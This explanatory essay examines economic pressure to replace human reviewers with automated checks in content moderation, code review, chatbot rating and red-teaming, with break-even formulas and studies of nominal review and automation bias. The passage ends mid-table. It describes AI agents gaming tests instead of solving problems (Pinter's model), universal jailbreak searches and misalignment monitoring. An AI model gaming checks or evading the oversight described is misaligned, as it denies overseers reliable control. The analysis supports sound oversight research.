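# Economic Pressure to Replace Human Reviewers in AI Oversight

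## What human reviewers do in AI oversight

A human reviewer is a person paid to judge whether a post, a code change, or a model's output or behaviour is acceptable. Social networks employ reviewers to decide which posts stay up. Software companies have engineers read one another's code before it goes into a product, and AI developers pay people to compare a chatbot's answers or to attack a new model before release. An automated check is a model or program that makes the same judgement. Simple versions such as spam filters are old, but a language model can now read the post or the code and give a verdict with reasons, often for a small fraction of the cost of a reviewer's time, and employers have started to ask how many reviewers they still need.

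Researchers call most of this work human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it, and the oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person who approves every item and never changes anything does not meet that standard. Reviewing posts written by people also belongs here, because on the large platforms software makes many of the decisions about those posts, and the reviewer is partly checking or finishing the software's work.

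### Four items under review

According to Meta's *How review teams work*, as it stood in November 2024, software handled the clear cases among Facebook posts. Bullying is often unclear because it depends on how two people know each other. Uncertain posts went to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who could pass them up to policy specialists. Meta ranked the posts in the reviewers' queue by how much harm they might do, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules. If a post was removed, the user who wrote it could appeal. According to Meta's *Appealed content*, another reviewer then looked at the post, and if that person disagreed with the removal, a further reviewer decided, though software also handled some appeals. Meta has since cut human moderators in favour of AI, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely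 Broken*.

Code changes are reviewed differently. Suppose an engineer rewrites the part of a program that calculates refunds. In Google's published account of its own practice, the engineer uploads the change to a review tool, which displays the differences from the existing code and can add automated comments. A colleague reads the change and asks questions, and the engineer revises it. They may repeat this several times before the colleague marks the change "looks good to me". The engineer cannot add the change to the shared code without that mark. The mark is an approval gate, a point that nothing passes until a reviewer or a check approves it. Google wants three approvals: one from an engineer who confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone who has shown that they know the programming language's conventions.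 One person can often give all three.

For the third item, a rater sees a question put to a chatbot, such as one about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and picks the better of two answers. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* describes this task. Developers ask for a comparison because people find it easier, and do it more reliably, than scoring one answer out of ten, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Thousands of people rated and moderated the output of Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic, according to a Guardian report that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The work resembles piecework, and one worker described dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* put their pay at $16 to $21 an hour. A model can do this task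 in the same form. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators and four language models judged the same 150 pairs, all choosing between win, tie and lose.

The last item is a whole model, shortly before release. Red-teaming means using people or AI to probe a new system systematically for risks, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how a human campaign works. Staff first decide which threats matter and recruit outside testers with relevant knowledge, such as natural scientists or speakers of a particular language. They give the testers an early version without safeguards to learn what the model is capable of, or a later one to check whether the safeguards hold. The testers try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into planning an attack, and record what worked. Staff then decide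 whether each example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and they turn good examples into automated tests for later models. Developers use both people and machines because people tend to find a wider variety of attacks and machines can produce far more of them. Before the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had experts and external testers look for gaps and also spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

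### The jobs inside the job

A human reviewer's most obvious job is to catch errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts break the rules. An automated check flags 40 of the 50, so its detection rate, the share of real errors it catches, is 80 percent. It also flags 19 of the 950 acceptable posts, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 posts catches 35 of the 50, but the check had already flagged 30 of those 35. The reviewer's added detection, the share of errors that only the reviewer catches, is therefore 5 in 50, or 10 percent. If the reviewer's misses were independent of the check's, the reviewer would be expected to catch about 7 of the 10 posts the check missed, rather than 5. If this shortfall persists in larger samples, the reviewer and the check have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to miss the same posts and the reviewer adds less than a 70 percent detection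 rate suggests.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts that a later audit found a 93 percent error rate. Human review clearly helped, but 44 percent of the alleged frauds were still mistaken when a reviewer took part.

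The same three legal scholars list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, only some of which concern accuracy. A person may be there to slow decisions down, to protect the dignity of those affected, or to preserve a job. Across the four kinds of review, four functions besides catching errors matter most.

One job of human reviewers is to supply labels, the recorded verdicts that developers use to train and measure machines. Meta used every reviewer's decision to train its software. When people rate chatbot answers, the main purpose is to produce labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual method in four steps. First, people rank a model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output.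 Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring outputs. Not every rating is used for training in this way. Google told the Guardian that its raters' work helps to measure its systems and does not directly alter its models.

Coyne also asks what standing the raters have. They may be applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may be giving evidence about whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some authority over how the system behaves because they are a representative sample of the public. A model that accurately predicts the designers' verdicts could replace raters in the first role, and perhaps the second, but it is hard to see how predicting the public's votes would give a model the public's authority.

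Hearing appeals is a separate job from making the original decision, even where the same staff do both. *User Appeals*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), lists three purposes for appeals: correcting mistakes, giving users a voice, and finding out where people misunderstand the rules. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of policy submissions on algorithmic decisions, found that submissions defended human review both as quality control and as a way to uphold dignity. Only a few mentioned that human review also brings bias, delay and cost, and that it is hard to scale.

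Human reviewers are also responsible for mistakes. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that someone who will bear the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to prevent it. This works only if that person has the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people answerable for harm they had no real means of stopping gives an illusion of control.

Reviewers also learn the work by reviewing it, which is the part of their job most easily overlooked. Google's account of code review ranks catching bugs below making sure that other people can understand the code as it ages. It also stresses how much knowledge passes between author and reviewer. Authors who become proficient in one part of the codebase often become its owners and then review other people's changes to it. Reviewing therefore trains future reviewers, a benefit that counts of bugs caught don't measure.

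### From assistance to full replacement

"Replacing the reviewers" can mean anything from giving them a better tool to closing the department. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a useful way to tell the cases apart. A person can be a gate, without whose action no decision comes out at all, or a switch, who can step in and change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. A compulsory signature is a gate even if the signing is pure routine. Five forms of replacement, from the weakest to the strongest, look like this for the reported post:

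1. The machine assists. Software highlights a phrase or suggests a verdict, and a person still decides every case.
2. The machine sorts, and people see only some items. This is risk routing: software estimates the risk of each post, settles the low-risk ones itself and sends the rest to a reviewer.
3. People audit a sample. The automated check decides everything, and reviewers afterwards examine a random share of its decisions, which is a sampling audit.
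4. People hear appeals only. A reviewer sees the post if somebody contests the decision, and otherwise never.
5. No person is involved at any stage.

The important difference is between sorting and auditing. With risk routing, a person still decides what happens to the posts that the software passes on. An audit usually happens after a decision has taken effect, so, as Baum and Laux point out, it changes how the system treats future cases but not the one under review. Unlike appeals, though, audits cover errors that nobody complained about. Appeals are a much weaker safeguard for code than for posts, because people whose posts disappear have good reason to object, but nobody is likely to complain about a faulty refund calculation until refunds go wrong.

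Real arrangements mix these forms. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) described Facebook using people both to judge posts that software had flagged and to hear appeals against removals. Current thinking leans towards having people review only selected cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that constant manual checking is costly and tiring and that reviewers disagree about what counts as correct. It concludes that the field needs "selective human oversight" but doesn't specify which cases should go to a person or who that person should be.

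Some automated checks add oversight without replacing human reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring for signs of misaligned behaviour in all traffic where the model uses outside tools. No staff could have read all of that traffic, so the monitoring added checks where there had been none. An automated check replaces a reviewer only if a person would previously have looked at the item. Software can do both within a single company. Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. Software then took over some of those reports from reviewers and also added checks by scanning posts that nobody had reported. Meta moved its reviewers towards the severe and difficult cases.

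### The argument for worry

The concern about replacement is easiest to examine as an argument with five premises:

1. Automated checks become much cheaper per item than people.
2. The organisation that makes the decision does not bear all the harm from missed errors.
3. The measures that organisations use to justify removal can miss the errors that matter most.
4. Once people stop checking, the ability to check decays, and it is slow to rebuild.
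5. Existing rules and customers do not prevent removal.

Conclusion: organisations will often remove human review prematurely.

An automated check is adequate here if someone has shown that it meets a stated detection target for a stated class of errors, including rare and severe ones. One way to show this is to hide known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real items and count how many the check finds. Removing human reviewers is premature if it happens before the check is adequate, even if the check turns out to have been good enough all along.

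Low cost gives organisations a motive to replace human reviewers. This motive is harmless if an organisation bears all the damage from its own mistakes, because it would keep its reviewers for as long as they prevented more damage than they cost. The argument therefore needs the second premise, which concerns the share of harm borne, meaning the part of the damage from a missed error that falls on whoever missed it. If a platform leaves up a threat, for example, most of the harm falls on the person threatened.

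The premise about measurement means that the worry also applies to well-meaning managers. Suppose that 20 posts in 10,000 are credible threats of violence and that the automated check misses every one. Its overall accuracy drops by only a fifth of a percentage point, so a manager who looks only at the average will think the check works. The mistake then becomes hard to undo because unaided detection, the detection rate of people working without the automated check, decays. A company that wants its reviewers back may find that the skilled ones have left and that nobody has trained successors. A law or a large customer could still require human review, so the argument needs the premise that, at present, they mostly do not.

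The conclusion is qualified by "often" and depends on how large each effect is. Even if outsiders bear part of the harm, lawsuits and lost customers might shift enough of it back to companies to keep them careful. Content moderation offers at least one example of what worries people. In 2020 the pandemic abruptly reduced the number of human moderators, and platforms turned to automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued at the time that the change should be temporary. Six years later, York and McSherry (2026) wrote for the same group in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it had become permanent, without many of the safeguards critics had asked for. They added that automation can benefit moderators by sparing them from looking at horrific material for little pay.

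The strongest reply to the argument is that much human review was already poor. Crootof, Kaminski and Price report that people placed in automated processes are often ineffective, and one reason is nominal review, in which the organisation records that a person checked the item but the person almost never changes the outcome. Some of the raters who compared chatbot answers said they were guessing because they had no time to find out which answer was right. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped the preferences they had just stated. But the paper also found that model judges relied on superficial cues, and warned against treating them as a straightforward replacement. A defender of removal can accept all five premises and still dispute the argument's assumption that reviewers were catching errors that would otherwise have got through.

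## When removing a reviewer saves money

A company that already runs an automated check has to decide whether a human reviewer on top of it is worth the money. The reviewer earns their keep only through errors that the machine would have let through, and only to the extent that the company would have paid for those errors. The company therefore saves money by dropping the reviewer when

*cost of a human review > error rate × added detection × harm per missed error × share of harm borne*

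The error rate is the share of items that are faulty. Multiplying it by added detection gives the chance that a review catches a fault the machine missed. The last two factors convert that chance into an amount of money.

Factories have long used a simpler version. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) sets out the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming's 1986 criterion for parts arriving from a supplier. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects every part if the defect rate is higher than the result. If inspection costs $1 and an accepted defect costs $50, inspecting every part saves money when more than 2 percent are defective. Deming's formula has no term for added detection or for the share of harm borne, and the assumptions in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* help explain why. They are that the manufacturer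 tests every finished product before it leaves, and that a bad part always makes the product fail. The manufacturer therefore finds every bad part in the factory and pays for the repair. A platform has no such final test for the threats it misses, and the harm falls on other people.

### A worked example

Suppose a human review costs $10 and 2 percent of items are faulty. The machine alone misses 30 percent of the faults, while the machine and reviewer together miss 15 percent. The reviewer therefore catches an additional 15 percent of the faults, or about one for every 333 reviews. Each additional catch costs the company $3,333 in reviews, so human review covers its cost only if a missed fault would cost the company at least that much.

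Suppose a missed fault does $8,000 of damage and the company bears 30 percent of it. Each $10 review then prevents $24 of expected harm, of which $7.20 would have fallen on the company. The company removes the reviewer because each review costs it more than it saves, even though the total harm prevented is worth more than the review costs.

Now let the machine improve until it misses 10 percent of faults alone and 7 percent with the reviewer. The break-even point rises to $16,667, which is more than twice the whole damage from a fault. Removal is now right for everyone, including the people who suffer from the faults that remain. For 10,000 items, the two cases look like this:

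| | Earlier machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 200 | 200 |
| Faults missed without the reviewer | 60 | 20 |
| Faults missed with the reviewer | 30 | 14 |
| Cost of human review | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total harm that human review prevents | $240,000 | $48,000 |
| Part of that harm the company would have borne | $72,000 | $14,400 |

The conflict of interest remains when machines improve, but it moves from moderate faults to severe ones. The company and society disagree whenever the total harm from a fault lies between the break-even point and the break-even point divided by the share of the harm the company bears. That range runs from $3,333 to about $11,100 with the earlier machine, and from $16,667 to about $55,600 with the improved one. If a fault does $40,000 of damage and the company bears $12,000 of it, the company would keep its reviewers with the earlier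 machine but remove them with the improved one, although society would still want them.

The price of the automated check does not appear in the formula because the company pays it whether or not it keeps the reviewer. That price can be very low. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026), an account of AI code review at the data-backup company Rewind, reports an average of about $0.73 per code change, though large changes can cost more than $12. A low price matters mainly because it leads companies to install the machine, which then catches most of the faults the reviewer would have caught. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 60 percent of faults when working alone. Before the machine is installed, the break-even point is only $833, so a company that bears $2,400 per fault saves money by paying for the review. Afterwards the break-even point is $3,333, and the same company loses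 money on the review, even though the reviewer is no worse and no more expensive than before.

Because the decision depends on a threshold, a company may go from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing after a modest change in the AI. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives similar jumps in a model of a worker who can hand tasks to an AI. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can move the worker from checking the AI's output to using it unchecked.

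All-or-nothing review makes sense only when the items look alike. If software can sort them by risk, the company should apply the formula to each group separately. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 items have a fault rate of 11 percent, the rest have a rate of 1 percent, and the reviewer catches an additional 15 percent of faults in both groups. With the earlier machine, the break-even point is about $600 per fault for the risky group and $6,667 for the others. A company that bears $2,400 per fault would keep reviewers for the risky items and drop them for the rest. Risk routing preserves some of the review that the company would otherwise have cut, but the company's choice still differs from what is best for society, because a social cost of $8,000 per fault justifies human review of both groups.

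All of this requires figures for the error rate and added detection, and a company that only guesses them has not shown that its check is adequate.

### The race between two costs

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) try to turn this kind of reasoning into a theory of the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task.

The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The fuller version of this formula also divides by the stock of public and proprietary knowledge. A company automates the task once this cost falls below the wage of a person who could do it.

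The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to become apparent, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment may take years to recognize. That wait is expensive even if the check itself takes an hour, because whoever approved the work remains answerable for it throughout. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often predict the outcome. A company verifies the work if the cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for the check.

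The two thresholds divide tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Is a machine cheaper than a person? | Does checking fit the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes |
| Pure Tacit | No | No |

More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second. Tasks therefore change from "no" to "yes" in the middle column, while the last column stays the same. Artisan tasks become safe industrial ones. Pure tacit tasks, which no company could afford to check even before, move into the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies can have them done cheaply and nobody verifies the result. One of the paper's examples is auditing every line of a huge AI-written codebase.

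The verification budget corresponds to the right-hand side of the decision rule. In the worked example with the earlier machine, the company would pay at most $7.20 for a check that costs $10, so the task falls in the Runaway Risk Zone. If the company had to bear all the harm, its budget would be $24 and the same task would be in the Safe Industrial Zone. Unverified deployment can therefore be rational for the company, because it keeps everything it saves by automating while other people bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues show this with a formula in which each company bears only a fraction of the social cost of its unverified work. At any fraction below one, companies verify less than a planner acting for society would, and as the fraction approaches zero, they stop verifying. Catalini and colleagues add that one company's checking also produces tools and precedents that help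 others, a benefit no company counts when it sets its budget.

Given the two cost formulas, the paper proves that enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate, and that the share of tasks companies can both automate and check can never exceed the share people can afford to check. Larger budgets and faster feedback raise the share people can afford to check. The formulas are assumptions, and the core model takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so it cannot show that companies choose budgets that are too small. That claim is part of an extension that the paper only sketches, leaving the full treatment to a later version.

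The argument depends heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that AI systems drift away from what people want as the gap between automation and verification widens. Without that drift, the Runaway Risk Zone may be harmless, because skipping a check that costs more than it is worth is dangerous only if the unchecked work is often bad. With the improved machine in the worked example, even a company that bore all the harm would pay at most $4.80 for the $10 check. The task would sit in the Runaway Risk Zone, yet dropping the reviewer would be the right decision.

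The other assumption is that verification stays expensive, which is partly a matter of definition. Whenever somebody turns a check into something a machine can run, such as a unit test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so "verification" covers only what machines cannot yet check. They do consider using AI to verify AI, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. But they assume that a maker and a checker with the same architecture have the same blind spots, so they multiply the drift by a penalty "much greater than one". This penalty is assumed rather than measured, yet it is the most important number for deciding whether to replace reviewers. If the two machines' errors are only weakly correlated, a cheap automated check does lower the cost of verification.

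*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how companies will buy and combine the services of AI agents, takes a more moderate position. It also starts from the premise that agents make output cheaper to produce without making it equally cheaper to defend, but it expects the gap to shrink wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools. This seems the safer view, because better tools can make verification much cheaper in some fields but not in others.

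### Can owners check too much?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026) shows that when wages and prices can change, companies that bear only part of the harm do not necessarily check too little.

In the model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. Owners can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity, but in one extension they can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to pass without solving the problem. The more an owner spends on verification, the less weight the agent puts on the score.

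Suppose first that one company's misbehaving agents do no harm to other companies. Each owner chooses how much to verify at the going wage. If all owners verify more, their agents do more useful work, and the companies want more people to work alongside them. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, and the profit-seeking agents return to some of their gaming, so the extra verification achieves less than each owner expected. In this case, owners buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

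Risk shared across companies has the opposite effect, because it pushes owners toward buying too little verification. In the full model, every bit of diverted capacity raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income. Pinter imagines several companies that rely on the same software service, which any one company's agent might disrupt. The paper cites Tully and colleagues, who detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Each owner is too small to affect the overall probability of such a loss, and so ignores it when deciding how much to verify. Owners therefore leave out two benefits of verification. It makes the common loss less likely, and it makes useful work more attractive to the agents, because companies can expect to keep more of their profits. Whether owners buy too much or too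 little verification depends on whether these benefits outweigh the wage effect, which the theory alone doesn't settle.

The model does have a definite result about how owners should divide their money between AI capacity and verification. If owners start from the split they would choose for themselves and together move a little spending from capacity to verification, welfare rises, as long as the shared risk is real and its feedback on agents' behaviour is not too strong. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output does not fall, while the agents divert less and the common loss becomes less likely. By the same calculation, a small shift from verification to capacity lowers welfare.

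How far this carries over to human reviewers is debatable. Verification in the model changes what an agent chooses to do, whereas a moderator or code reviewer catches individual faults after the agent has produced them. The model also has no equivalent of the person who receives a threat that a platform failed to remove, because harm in the model spreads only through the common loss. The model is best read as a warning against treating every cut in checking as a market failure. It does not undermine the worked example, in which one company acts while wages and prices stay the same.

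The size of these effects is also still largely unknown. To get plausible values for a simpler version of the model without verification, Pinter asked four language models about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software companies. Under their central answers, agents would divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Shared risk would add at most about an eighth of a percentage point to diversion. These results come from applying a theory to language models' guesses, and the low diversion largely reflects those guesses.

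### Pressure from volume, rivals and budgets

Companies often start to question human review because the work piles up. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that used Codex, the company's coding agent, to write every line of an internal product. Three engineers, later seven, oversaw about 1,500 code changes in five months, and human capacity for quality assurance became the bottleneck. The team made human review optional and moved almost all review to other agents. It also let changes through with few compulsory checks, on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that having so few checks would be irresponsible where agents produce less, and that the results depend on tools built for this one project.

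North reports the same pressure at Rewind, where engineers were merging about forty changes a day. A corrected typo and a change to the barrier between customers' data both had to wait for a senior engineer. Rewind now lets an AI reviewer approve some low-risk changes alone. About 40 percent of changes qualified for this in the reviewer's first two weeks, one of which was a trial in which its verdicts had no effect. Many of these changes were routine version updates, and the company expects the share to fall.

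Volume affects the decision by raising the cost of a review above the reviewer's pay. In the worked example with the earlier machine, suppose waiting for a reviewer costs another $15 per item. The review now costs $25, the break-even point is $8,333, and removing the reviewer appears right for everyone. But if the company could clear the queue by hiring more reviewers at the original $10 per item, the delay results from understaffing and should not count against human review. Whether the company can do this depends on the work, since moderators of ordinary posts are easier to find than engineers who understand how a system isolates its customers from one another.

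Speed also matters less where mistakes are hard to undo, such as a threat that its target has already read. If a team can reverse a faulty code change within minutes, each missed error does less harm, which is a sound reason to review less.

Competition adds to the pressure. In the first version of the worked example, a company that keeps its reviewers for the public's sake is $2.80 per item worse off than a rival that drops them. It could charge more for checked work, but only if customers can tell it from unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues argue that customers often cannot, so cheap, unchecked work drives out checked work, much as bad used cars can drive good ones off the market. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer it as theory and do not measure how often it happens.

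The formula also leaves out the one-off cost of dismissing reviewers. A company that dismisses its own staff may owe severance pay and lose people who know its products. When a contractor employs the reviewers, as GlobalLogic did for Google's raters, the client may be able to reduce or end the contract instead. That makes reviewers easier to remove without improving the automated check, and it could change the decision for a company close to break-even.

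Budgets can have a similar effect. Suppose a manager believes that every dollar spent on computing brings in $1.50. A $10 review then has to save the company $15 to match that return, which raises the break-even point in the first example from $3,333 to $5,000. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to replace human expertise with computing power for this kind of reason, though Pinter's result suggests that they can go too far. But money doesn't always decide the matter. According to North, the obstacle at Rewind was safety, never the cost of running the AI reviewer.

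### What keeps reviewers employed

A company has the most dependable reason to keep a reviewer when it would pay for the mistakes itself. If an engineer rewrites a refund calculation and the new code pays customers too much, the company loses money and has a strong reason to look for the error. If the code pays them too little, the customers lose money, and the company suffers only if they notice and complain. The same reviewer may therefore be worth the cost to the company for catching overpayments but not for catching underpayments.

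OpenAI's internal product is a useful test of the second premise in the argument for worry, that companies do not bear all the harm. Its users were mostly OpenAI's own staff, with some outside testers, so the company probably bore most of the harm from a bad change. It still made human review optional, because there were many changes and mistakes were easy to correct. A company can therefore drop its reviewers without shifting harm onto others, so their removal alone is weak evidence that it has shifted harm.

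Customers can make a company behave as if it bore more of the harm. Rewind stores backups of other companies' critical data, and a leak between customers could lose it those customers. Its AI reviewer is never allowed to approve changes to authentication, secrets or encryption on its own, however high its confidence. Audits matter too. North reports that Rewind involved its compliance lead from the start, and that a person must merge any change an AI wrote, so that no AI both writes and ships code. *Redrawing the AI Map* points to a related commercial reason. A customer who cannot cheaply verify an output will not treat it as interchangeable with one from a provider that stands behind its work, even if the two look identical.

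Catalini and colleagues expect companies to keep expert reviewers where failure is expensive for the company, as in health care, finance and defence. They also predict that customers will pay extra for work with a credible "human-approved" label, and that some companies will compete by insuring the results of their AI systems. Concern for its reputation can also give a company a reason to keep reviewers, but only if outsiders learn about an error and can trace it to the company. Reputation offers little protection when the damage takes years to appear, or when thousands of people each suffer a small loss.

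A reviewer may be worth more than the errors they catch. If each verdict also gives the company a label worth $3 for training its software, the net cost of the $10 review is $7. The break-even point in the first example falls to $2,333, so the company that bears $2,400 per fault now keeps its reviewer. Using reviews to train junior staff can have the same effect. But the value of labels may not protect reviewers for long. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse," in which each correction an expert makes becomes data for a system that will need fewer corrections. As the software learns from the reviewer, added detection falls and the company has less reason to pay for reviews.

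## Human review that catches few errors

A reviewer can also add little because they barely check the work. Removing such review barely reduces protection, even when the machine performs poorly. But approval records alone are not enough to identify where reviewers are barely checking.

### Nominal review and rare errors

Human review is nominal only if the reviewer would almost never change the outcome, even when an item is faulty. A high approval rate does not establish this, because careful reviewers also approve nearly everything when nearly everything is sound. Suppose Anna and Ben each approved 998 of 1,000 items. Anna's items contained 2 faults and she caught both, while Ben's contained 40 and he caught 2. Anna's detection rate is 100 percent and Ben's is 5 percent, so only Ben's review is nominal.

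A manager can tell Anna and Ben apart by giving each of them 20 seeded errors. Anna should catch nearly all of them and Ben about one. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, or the test won't show how well either reviewer does on ordinary work. Rechecking a random sample of approved items would also show that Ben misses errors, since 100 of his would contain about four faults. It would reveal much less about Anna, because faults are so rare in the items she reviews that a sample of 100 would probably be clean whether or not she was paying attention.

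Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people catch dangerous commands. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, but that rate could reflect either careful review of mostly safe commands or approval without checking. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check let through 116 of the same commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have been expected to stop about 16. Adding the testers'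 review to the automated check therefore raised the share of dangerous commands caught by about 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the approval requests with its own check. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and developers protecting their own files may review more carefully. Real users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do push back on some kinds of request, though they may reject a plan for reasons of taste. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, conceded that the switch was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully. The case for removing the requests therefore depends on how carefully each user reviews them.

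### Traces of thin review

Few organisations plant errors, so researchers often look for indirect signs. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, found that 64.7 percent of code changes in five large software projects went through review without a comment ("LGTM" stands for "looks good to me"). When they read reviews by hand, superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among those without comments. Changes reviewed without comment also tended to be altered more after approval, but the problems they were meant to fix were not significantly more likely to be reopened.

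A missing comment is weak evidence of nominal review, because an engineer may read a small change closely and find nothing to say. Reopened problems are also a weak measure, because they include only the faults that somebody noticed. Older research suggests that thin review lets more defects through. The software researcher Doğan cites a study of three open-source projects in which changes with little review participation were more likely to have defects after release. Doğan also cites a study of 3,126 projects that linked more review to fewer later problems. Both studies report correlations, and projects that review more may also be more careful in other ways.

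Reviewers may also check less as they get used to a machine's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

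Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because, they argue, reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. The drop in comments is poor evidence for habituation, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Without one, nobody can calculate a detection rate. In any case, the reviewers approved well under half of what they saw.

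### Why a good machine makes its reviewers worse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice from the machine, and errors of omission when they miss a problem it did not flag.

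Even experts sometimes follow wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

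Reviewers are at particular risk of missing errors when a machine tells them where to look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), code reviewers who started from an automated review kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it flagged. This helps if the errors are in those parts, but it leaves less attention for the rest of the code.

Not every study finds this bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and participants from the US Military Academy were both more likely to discount correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice, though the experiment could not measure omissions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was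 much weaker, or absent, when experts did work that resembled their own. The radiologists show that expertise is not always enough, but the pattern suggests that much of the problem is that reviewers lack reasons to check.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to fix the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate, because each careful check is less likely to find an error.

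### The contracting paradox

An employer might try to solve this by paying reviewers for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this becomes expensive, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*. A careful check costs the reviewer $1 worth of time and attention and catches 80 percent of the AI's errors. A reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's answer unchanged. The employer cannot see effort, so it pays *R* for every correct answer.

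1. Without effort, the answer is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer expects to earn *R*(1 − *p*).
2. With effort, the answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it. The reviewer expects to earn *R*(1 − 0.2*p*), less the $1 of effort.
3. Effort therefore raises expected pay by 0.8*pR* and costs $1. It is worthwhile only if *R* is at least 1.25/*p*.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per correct answer | Errors caught per 1,000 items | Pay per error caught |
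|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | 80 | about $150 |
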